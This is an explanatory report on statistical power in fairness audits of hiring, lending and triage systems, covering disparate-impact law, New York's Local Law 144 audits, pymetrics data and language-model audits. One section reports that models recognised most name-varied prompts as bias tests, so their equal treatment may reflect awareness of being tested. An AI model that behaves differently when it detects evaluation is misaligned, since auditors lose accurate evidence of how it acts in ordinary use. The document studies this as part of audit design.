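1. The plaintiff presents evidence, usually statistical, that the practice excludes the group disproportionately.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
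3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

Sample size matters mainly at the first step. Courts have accepted Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, with significance levels of 10%, 5% or 1%. The choice of level affects who can bring a successful case. With 385 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 40%, the power is about 88% at the 10% level, 80% at the 5% level and 59% at the 1% level.

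Some courts also consider practical significance, meaning whether the difference is large enough to matter. They sometimes use the four-fifths ratio, but often use other measures. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the four-fifths rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court said judges should not treat it as "generally decisive". A ratio below 0.8 may not establish a case if the sample is small, and a ratio above 0.8 does not automatically clear an employer.

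Federal agencies are now abandoning the guidelines. The Justice Department said in a June 2026 opinion that they are unconstitutional as well as unlawful because they encourage employers to consider race. OPM then removed references to them from its regulations. According to the National Law Review, EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive provisions, effective January 2027. The change would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

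Rescinding the guidelines leaves the Civil Rights Act in force. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair and a critic of the current administration's policy, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the act's disparate-impact provisions still protect applicants from unfair screening software. Private lawsuits also continue. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a judge ruled that federal law can treat a software vendor as an employer if it screens applicants on its clients' behalf.

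### Four million applications screened by one vendor

US employment law usually assesses adverse impact one job at a time, but a vendor's records may cover hundreds of jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines adverse impact both for individual jobs and across a vendor's jobs, using data from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

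Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published similar overall figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They compared each racial group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group and flagged the position if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

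| Group | Positions tested | Flagged | Flagged after Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After correction, about 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions that remained flagged for their own group. The correction had the largest effect for Hispanic applicants, for whom about six of the 46 flagged positions remained flagged. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate individual employers.

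Combining results across positions can hide disparities or create them. If a tool favours men for some jobs and women for others, the gaps can cancel out in the total. If men and women tend to apply for different jobs, the total can show a gap that doesn't exist for any single job. Suppose a tool passes 80% of applicants for a warehouse job and 40% for a finance job, with no difference between men and women for either. If three-quarters of the men apply for the warehouse job and three-quarters of the women apply for the finance job, with the rest applying for the other job, the overall pass rates are 70% for men and 50% for women, a ratio of 0.71.

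Testing positions separately avoids this problem but leaves far fewer applicants in each test. The average position received 2,404 applications, but only 40% of applicants reported their race. If the average position had the same racial makeup as the whole dataset, it had about 86 applicants known to be Black and 342 known to be white. The table shows what such comparisons could detect at a base rate of 58%.

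| Records used | Black applicants | White applicants | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average position | 86 | 342 | 16.7 points |
| One average position, if everyone had reported their race | 214 | 852 | 10.6 points |
| All applications to one average model | 270 | 1,076 | 9.4 points |
| All 1,746 positions | about 150,000 | about 597,000 | 0.4 points |

A test of the average position alone could reliably detect a disparity only if the true ratio was about 0.71 or lower. It would have about a 49% chance of detecting a ratio of 0.8, and only a 16% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the overall figures. A position that was not flagged could therefore have a substantial disparity.

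The third row is possible because the 1,746 positions shared 555 models. An auditor could combine the positions that use the same model, which would increase the sample without mixing different scoring systems. Applicants might still differ between positions, so the auditor should compare groups within each position and average the gaps.

The number of flagged positions is somewhat uncertain because the tests treat the most-selected group as a fixed comparison group, although it is known only after the results are in. This produces too many false positives. With four groups of equal size and identical long-run selection rates, a given group would be significantly below the highest about 6% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected for a comparison chosen in advance. That rate would still produce only about 48 flags for Black applicants, compared with the 136 found, but the share of false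 discoveries after correction may exceed the intended 5%.

The tests also treat applications as independent. Many of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so a person's outcomes at different positions tend to be similar. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. But most people applied only once, so this probably has little effect on the test for a typical position.

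Bommasani and colleagues estimate that equal rates at the flagged positions would have produced another 11,513 recommendations for Black applicants. The estimate probably overstates the gaps at those positions, because they were selected for having large observed gaps. It also leaves out applicants who did not report their race and disparities at positions that the tests missed. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell how much of any gap reflected job-relevant differences.

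### New York City's Local Law 144

New York's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish impact ratios for certain hiring tools. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, and uses the median score as the cut-off for tools that return scores. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if a tool's ratio is very low.

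Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the calculation with a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. With so few applicants, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09, and an audit would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a true disparity of that size. The law requires this ratio but not the interval or a significance test.

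The median is a convenient cut-off for auditors because it puts the overall selection rate near 50%, where the ratio is fairly stable. But an employer may use a much higher cut-off. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a small group scores 0.2 standard deviations lower on average than the others. About 42% of the group will score above the median, compared with 50% of the others, for a ratio of 0.84. If the employer interviews only people above a score that 10% of the others exceed, about 6.9% of the group will qualify, for a ratio of 0.69.

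Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule is based on a group's share of the data, although precision depends on the number of people in the group. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor can leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to detect a disparity of 3.2 percentage points at a base rate of 50%. In a pool of 1,000, the auditor has to include a group of 20, for which the smallest detectable disparity is 32 points. The groups left out are often Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and American Indians and Alaska Natives.

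An auditor can use test data if an employer has too few records for what the rules call a "statistically significant bias audit". This wording confuses an audit's sample size with its result. An audit of a perfectly fair tool will usually find no significant difference, however many applicants it covers. A rule based on power would set the smallest disparity an audit must be able to detect, and allow test data if there are too few records to detect it.

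Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 75% of the reports used historical records and 16% used test data, while the source of the rest was unclear. Some test data had little connection with real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another audit's test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

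Reports based on real records often do not show which employer's applicants they describe. The law allows auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's example calculation also appears to combine positions. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, probably because they came from the same analysis, and a reader could mistake these for independent confirmations.

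Just over half of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Real racial disparities would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because there are more racial groups than sexes and they are often smaller. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest had no clear pattern. Interpreting any of these results requires the number of applicants in each group, which at least one vendor's public report left out.

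Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. About 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the highest rate is always the denominator. Auditors disagreed about which groups' rates could be the denominator. Using a very small group's rate can make every other group look disadvantaged, because a few lucky applicants can push that rate far above the others.

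### Applicants whose group is unknown

Missing demographic information creates uncertainty that confidence intervals do not include. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, more had withheld it than provided it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme selection rates a group could have if it included all the unknown applicants:

lowest rate = s/(a + x), highest rate = (s + x)/(a + x)

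Here a is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of them selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If a tool selects 40 of 100 known women and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. With ten times as many applicants and the same share whose sex is unknown, the confidence interval would be about two-thirds narrower, but these limits would not change.

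Under this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing applicants. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic makeup as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the limits by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. In the example, if it selected 22 of the 50, the women's rate would have to be between 31% and 51%.

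### Compliance and current status

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that nearly all of them use software to track applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. The researchers could find 2024 successors for 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. They knew of no enforcement action by the city.

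The published audits are not a representative sample of hiring tools. An employer with an unfavourable result has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, which would make the published ratios look better than those of tools in general. An earlier search by other researchers found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, but that result is weak evidence about tools whose audits were not published.

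HCAMag still described the law as binding on employers in mid-2026. The law's racial and sex categories come from the EEO-1 report, an annual count of employees that large companies submit to the federal government. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending that report, which would leave the city's rules referring to a discontinued federal form. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, treats recruitment software as high-risk by default and imposes duties on both providers and the employers that use it.

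### Groups too small for any finding

Ferrara and colleagues found that a group needs at least 35 members to yield any evidence of a disadvantage when a system rejects 90% of the whole population. The minimum rises to 71 when the system rejects 95%, and to 182 when it rejects 98%.

Reaching the minimum is not enough for reasonable power. Suppose applicants in general have a 10% chance of being selected by a system, but each member of a group of 35 has only a 5% chance. The result is significant only if the system rejects all 35, which has a probability of about 17%, so an audit would usually miss the disparity.

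The limit is much lower when rejections are less common, but the disparity still has to be large. If a system rejects half the population, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to show a disparity, and if it rejects 40%, the group needs at least eight. An audit report could state these limits beside each small group, so that readers can distinguish an acceptable result from one that was almost certain to pass because the group was so small.

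### Why error rates need more records

Comparing error rates takes more records because each rate is calculated from only some of the people. If 30% of a group of 1,000 people have a disease, only those 300 can be used to measure how often a medical model identifies it.

Two sets of power figures in *KAISEN* seem to conflict. With 8,000 patients per group, the paper reports 73% power to detect a 5-point gap, but also a minimum detectable effect of 1.6 points. A test with 80% power to detect 1.6 points would be almost certain to detect 5. Dividing the listed minimum effects by 0.30 makes the figures agree at every sample size. They probably conflict because the simulated test counted correctly identified patients as a share of everyone in the group, not just those with the disease. If 30% of people have the disease, a 5-point gap in the share of them correctly identified becomes a 1.5-point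 gap when measured over the whole group.

After this adjustment, the minimum detectable effect is about 15 points with 1,000 patients per group, 5.4 points with 8,000 and 4.4 points with 12,000. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power would take about 9,400 patients per group, more than *KAISEN*'s rough estimate of 8,000. A test restricted to patients with the disease would be more efficient, needing at most about 1,570 of them per group, or 5,200 patients in total per group if 30% have the disease.

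*KAISEN*'s simulated audits show that a larger gap can be harder to detect when one group is small. Error rates differed by 27 points between racial groups and by 19 points between people with and without reliable access to food. The racial gap was significant for only 11 of 16 diseases, while the food-access gap was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease on average, compared with 123 in the smaller food-access group. The 11-point gap between age groups was never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more.

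Measures that cover every possible cut-off can also lack statistical power. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) simulated tests that compare two groups' ROC curves for models used in education. An ROC curve shows how a model's rates of correct identifications and false alarms change with the cut-off. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. With 1,000 students split equally between two groups, the test reached 80% power only if the areas differed by at least 0.1. When 90% of the students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, power remained low even with 2,000 students.

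Hiring records also lack data on how rejected applicants would have performed. In an interview with HCAMag, Bana suggests advancing a small random sample of them and following their progress. The average pymetrics position had about 1,000 rejected applicants, so a 5% sample would contain about 50, only two of them known to be Black. An employer could use such a sample to check whether the tool rejects many capable people, but would have to combine results from many positions to compare its mistakes between groups.

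## What an audit that finds no disparity has shown

In one part of AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues let a language model ask for more information before deciding on a job application. The model asked in 17% of calls with Black women's names and 8% of calls with white women's names. A permutation test across all six groups found no significant difference (P = 0.78), but each group had only 60 calls. If the calls are independent, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about −3 to 20 points, so the data are compatible with both equal treatment and a gap of 15 points.

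A non-significant result is evidence only against disparities above a certain size. The auditor has to work out and report that size, and one popular method of calculating it does not work.

### Power calculated after the audit

After a non-significant result, some analysts calculate the power their test would have had if the true disparity equaled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, list 19 journals with articles that recommend power calculations after an experiment. They show that this "observed power" adds no information beyond the P value.

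Let z be the observed disparity divided by its standard error. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed power is approximately

Φ(|z| − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The P value also depends only on z, so each P value corresponds to a single observed power. The table includes the small chance of a significant result in the opposite direction.

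| P value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 1.00 | 5% |

Firm 1 hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The P value for this difference was about 0.10, so the observed power has to be just under 40%. In a test of this kind, a non-significant result cannot have high observed power.

A related method can set the upper limit on the true disparity too low. It treats a disparity that the audit was very likely to detect as the limit. Suppose an audit observes a disparity of 3 points with a standard error of 1.6 points (P = 0.06). The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, so the data do not rule out a true disparity of 6 points. An auditor using this method might rule it out anyway, because a true disparity of that size would have given a significant result 96% of the time.

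The method can also rank evidence in the wrong order. If a noisier audit finds the same 3-point gap with a standard error of 3 points (P = 0.32), the more precise audit counts as better evidence of equal treatment under the argument from power, even though its result was much closer to statistical significance. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

The confidence interval avoids both problems because it uses the estimate as well as the standard error. Hoenig and Heisey argue that power calculations add nothing once an interval is available. Their argument also weakens the advice from Brauer and colleagues to check, after a non-significant result, whether the design could have detected a plausible effect. That check is mainly useful when a published study gives no interval.

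A minimum detectable effect fixed in advance still describes what the design could detect, and it gives a rough limit on how large a disparity remains plausible after a non-significant result. A non-significant estimate is at most 1.96 standard errors from zero, and its interval extends another 1.96 beyond that, so the interval ends within 3.92 standard errors of zero, or 1.4 times the minimum detectable effect. With 1,000 independent trials and a base rate of 50%, any non-significant result rules out disparities above about 12.4 points, and the actual interval often rules out smaller ones too.

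Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) criticizes researchers for trusting power calculated before a study but distrusting power calculated afterwards, even when both rely on estimated effects. The criticism is fair for audits planned around the disparity found in a small pilot study, but it does not make observed power more informative. An auditor can avoid relying on an estimate by planning for the smallest disparity that would matter.

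### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the disparity is at least as large as a tolerance, δ. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the disparity is smaller than δ. The standard version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. The system passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the disparity lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

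To pass, the estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the tolerance on both sides. If the true disparity is zero, an 80% chance of passing leaves a 10% chance of missing on each side, and 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The tolerance must therefore be

δ = (1.645 + 1.28) × SE

and the number of independent trials per group is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

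where p is the base rate. For matched pairs, the discordance rate replaces 2p(1 − p). The table assumes a base rate of 50% and no true disparity.

| Tolerance | Trials per group for 80% power | Trials per group below which no result can pass | Matched pairs for 80% power, 10% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 42,800 | 13,500 | 8,560 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 3,400 | 2,140 |
| 5 points | 1,700 | 540 | 340 |

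These numbers are only about 9% higher than those needed to detect disparities of the same size. An unpaired audit of 1,000 trials, 500 in each group, cannot show that a disparity is below 5 points, even if the observed rates are exactly equal.

A small true disparity considerably increases the number of trials an audit needs. If the system favours one group by 1 point and the tolerance is 2 points, the audit needs about 30,900 trials per group, because the true disparity is only 1 point below the tolerance.

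*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for only one of the two tests. For a tolerance of 2 points and no true disparity, the formula requires about 7,700 trials per group. With that many trials, the system has an 80% chance of passing each test but only a 60% chance of passing both.

In the New York example, with 1,390 men and 1,181 women, the 90% interval for the disparity runs from 2.3 points in women's favour to 4.2 points against them. The tool would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points fixed in advance, but the same data would be inconclusive if the tolerance were 4 points.

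### Who has to prove what

In an equivalence test, as in the reverse test that Himmelreich and colleagues describe, the null hypothesis is that the system is unfair, so a company that wants to pass has a reason to collect more data. Hoenig and Heisey think the choice of null hypothesis deserves more attention than it gets. They argue that in public health and regulation, missing a real difference is often worse than reporting a false one.

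According to Singh and colleagues, an outside auditor who wants to establish unfairness should start by assuming that the disparity is within the tolerance, while an internal auditor who wants to be able to conclude that the model is fair might prefer to start by assuming that the disparity exceeds it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* also tests the assumption that a disparity is within tolerance, and allows a different limit in each direction.

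Tang and colleagues calculate a lower confidence limit for the disparity. If the limit is above the tolerance, the audit has established a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, the audit has established a disparity but has not shown that it is unacceptable. If it is zero, the audit has not established any disparity in the direction tested. None of these results shows that the disparity is acceptable, because showing that would require an upper confidence limit.

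Huang and Hooker pass a system if the interval is entirely inside the tolerance and fail it if the interval is entirely outside. Otherwise they report "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

Huang and Hooker apply this to car insurance prices that 34 companies in Illinois quoted for one standard driver in different postcodes. After adjustment for a state measure of risk and for location in Chicago, every company charged more in areas where most residents were not white. They require a company to meet two tolerances, a price gap of at most 5% and a price ratio of at least 0.80, which allows a price up to 25% higher. For three of the companies, the two tolerances give different results when applied separately.

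| Estimated price gap | 90% interval | Tolerance of 5% | Tolerance of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 12% to 16% | Fail | Pass |
| 25% | 22% to 28% | Fail | Insufficient information |
| 36% | 30% to 43% | Fail | Fail |

The industry disputes the measure of risk, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method. For these companies, the choice of tolerance matters more than the statistical uncertainty. The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the data, because any system would pass with a wide enough one.

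Presuming unfairness can cause acceptable systems to fail audits that are too small. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and a tool has a true disparity of 3 points. With 1,700 trials per group, it has a 32% chance of passing, and with 10,700 it has a 90% chance. A company that can construct cases can usually run the larger audit, but one that relies on records may be unable to pass. In the pymetrics data, the average position had too few applicants of known race for a tool to pass with any tolerance below about 10 points. A regulator who adopts this presumption therefore needs to accept constructed cases or records combined across employers.

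### An audit of five models with 40,726 requests

Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests to check whether two published disparities also occur in hiring, lending and medical triage. Both come from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which tested 14 models on requests for charitable aid. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14). When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants (0.017 to 0.116), and there was no effect for Black claimants. Lukk argues that differences in format could explain why audits of language models contradict one another.

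Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles for each of the three fields from AgentFairBench and paired each profile with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in sets of four. In the rankings used for the estimates, the researchers disguised the test by giving the four candidates profiles of different quality.

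Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Two of the rating comparisons came close to showing a preference for Black applicants, with gaps of 0.047 points in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending interval implies a P value of about 0.002, above the correction's limit of 0.0014 for the smallest of 36 P values. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that the data are compatible with a small, consistent advantage, and they do not report the hiring gap as zero.

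They then used Lukk's two estimates as tolerances. The table gives the results for Black applicants compared with white ones.

| Format and field | Minimum detectable effect | Tolerance | Could they exclude an effect as large as the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.042 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.026 points | 0.090 points | Yes |
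| Ranking, hiring, original data | 0.251 positions | 0.067 positions | No |
| Ranking, hiring, with extra data | 0.074 positions | 0.067 positions | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 positions | 0.067 positions | No |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.067 positions | No |

The hiring results show why an interval is more informative than a minimum detectable effect. For ratings, the design could reliably detect effects well below the tolerance, but the estimate was far enough from zero that the 90% interval reached 0.084 points, barely within the tolerance. For rankings with the extra data, the minimum detectable effect was larger than the tolerance, but the estimate was almost zero and the interval reached only 0.052 positions.

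The ranking result has two weaknesses. The researchers decided to quintuple the number of rankings after seeing that the original estimate was too imprecise. They also compared Black and white applicants against a tolerance taken from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, so the test does not directly rule out a penalty of that size for Asian applicants. More generally, a published estimate is a lenient tolerance if selection for significance has exaggerated it, and an effect half as large could still exist.

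### Planted disparities

An auditor can also check an audit by planting a disparity of known size and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted effects, but the audit could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. The check rules out a gross error in the analysis, but it does not show that the audit could find an effect of 0.067, the size of the penalty in dispute. Morla and colleagues also recovered a planted disparity, but a large one. They were testing a theory that predicts disparities grow as a model follows more elaborate procedures. They found no such growth, but they say their design lacked the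 power to refute the prediction.

Planting a disparity in the results tests only the statistics, not whether the models detected the names or behaved as they would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also reran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. They found a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black claimants (−0.133 to 0.544) and a ranking penalty of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants (−0.173 to 0.044). Both effects are in the same direction as in Lukk's study, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the models reproduce Lukk's results.

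### When the models recognise the test

A model may also treat groups equally because the test is obvious. In Lukk's experiment, models divided $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in names, most models gave everyone the same amount nearly every time, and the average racial gap was $36. When each person also had a different story, the gap was $121.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that their models always ranked otherwise identical applications as equal, whether they differed in the name or in a detail such as a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called 89% of the sets with different names a fairness or bias test without being prompted to say so, and just as many of the sets with different hobbies. The ties could therefore have occurred because the models identified the request as a test, or because the applications were otherwise identical,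 especially as the instructions allowed equal ranks. Either way, the ties provide no evidence about how the models rank applicants who differ in more than such details.

The order in which candidates were listed also affected the rankings. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that the design of an audit affects its result more than demographic bias does. But the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data do not establish which is larger.

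One check also produced a false disparity. With reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the two groups' names had appeared on different applications. In a comparison using the same applications, the effect of the wording was 0.01 points.

### A very narrow interval from 12 profiles

For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran report that Black applicants' selection rate was 0.2 points lower than white applicants', with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. That interval looks far too narrow for the number of trials. The estimate covers 12 profiles, ten names and five models, or 600 decisions per racial group. With a selection rate of 56%, 600 unpaired trials per group would give an interval of about ±5.6 points.

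The interval is narrow because every profile appeared under every name, and the names almost never changed a decision. One changed decision among 600 matched pairs is a difference of 0.17 percentage points and would give an interval from −0.49 to +0.16, which matches the published figures after rounding.

The result is strong evidence that these names hardly affected these five models' decisions on these 12 profiles. It is much weaker evidence about other applications. Suppose a name can sway the decision on one application in ten. A random set of 12 would include no such applications about 28% of the time, and the audit would then report a disparity of almost exactly zero. If the name changed the selection rate for the applications it can sway by 20 points, the disparity across all applications would be 2 points, well outside the published interval. To rule out a disparity of that size,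 an auditor would need more profiles, particularly borderline ones.

### How small a disparity should an audit be able to find?

Some critics, including Huang and Hooker, worry that very large samples make trivial gaps statistically significant, which is why some courts also consider practical significance. Others argue that even a small gap can affect many people when a system makes many decisions. If a system makes a million decisions about members of a disadvantaged group, a 1-percentage-point gap changes about 10,000 outcomes.

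Large samples can make trivial disparities statistically significant, which is a good reason not to rely on significance tests but a poor reason to avoid large samples. If a large audit finds a disparity of 0.3 percentage points with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5, the auditor can report that the disparity is real and below 1 point. A small audit could not establish either. How large a disparity to tolerate would still be in dispute.

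Small gaps can also grow when people face several decisions. If an applicant has to pass five stages, and each passes 50% of one group and 49% of another, the impact ratio is 0.98 at each stage but 0.90 overall. Similarly, someone with a 10% chance of an interview from each of ten employers has a 65% chance of getting at least one, compared with 61% for someone whose chance is 9% each time. Both calculations assume that the decisions are independent. If the employers all use the same software, the same people will tend to fail everywhere, so the gap may grow by less.

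Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, simulated how bias accumulates in a company with eight levels. Employees work on projects that succeed or fail at random, and each result raises or lowers their reputation. At each round of promotions, a random 15% of the staff at every level leave, and the remaining employees with the best reputations move up. Men and women perform equally well, but women gain less reputation from success, lose more from failure, and get fewer of the important projects. Men came to dominate the upper levels, and frequent small biases mattered more than rare large ones.

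The bias in this simulation is small only as a share of variance. Du and colleagues set gender to explain 2.2% of the variance in the credit for a project, which they translate into an average difference of 3%. In a population divided equally between men and women, 2.2% of the variance corresponds to a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a cut-off that passes half the men would pass only 38% of the women. An audit with about 270 trials per group would have an 80% chance of detecting this 12-point disparity. The simulation is therefore of little use for judging whether audits can detect gaps of 1 point, which are about a twelfth as large in standard deviations.

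Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation on which this model builds. They found that the large male advantage at the top appears only after decades of typical promotion cycles, and only with a constant bias in ratings and a low, constant departure rate unrelated to performance. The effect was weaker when more people left or when departures depended more on performance. Bias can therefore accumulate, but an auditor who relies on accumulation to justify a strict tolerance should specify how many decisions people face and how closely those decisions are related.

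### Setting a tolerance from stakes and volume

One way to set a tolerance is to decide how many changed outcomes a year would justify correcting or withdrawing the system, and divide that number by the decisions the system makes each year about the disadvantaged group. The table uses a limit of 500 changed outcomes a year. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing if there is no true disparity and 10% of pairs are discordant.

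| Decisions about the group each year | Outcomes changed by a 1-point gap | Tolerance | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 points | 340 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 1 point | 8,560 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 points | 3.4 million |

The limit should depend on the stakes, because 500 people missing out on interviews is less serious than 500 patients missing out on urgent care they should have received.

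Limiting every system to the same number of changed outcomes becomes impractical for very widely used systems. One could also object that a 1-point disadvantage is equally unfair to each applicant whether the system handles thousands of people or millions. A regulator could instead set a maximum gap for every system and a stricter one for those with high volumes. The four-fifths rule does not vary with volume. At a base rate of 50%, it allows a gap of 10 points, or 100,000 changed outcomes in a million decisions.

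When the audited system is a language model, the calls needed for a 1-point tolerance cost little, but producing 8,560 realistic and varied profiles is harder. At a tolerance of 0.05 points, the choice of names, profiles and instructions would probably affect the result more than the sampling error in the calculation. If an audit cannot reach the tolerance the stakes require, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive and give the interval, so readers can see which disparities remain possible.
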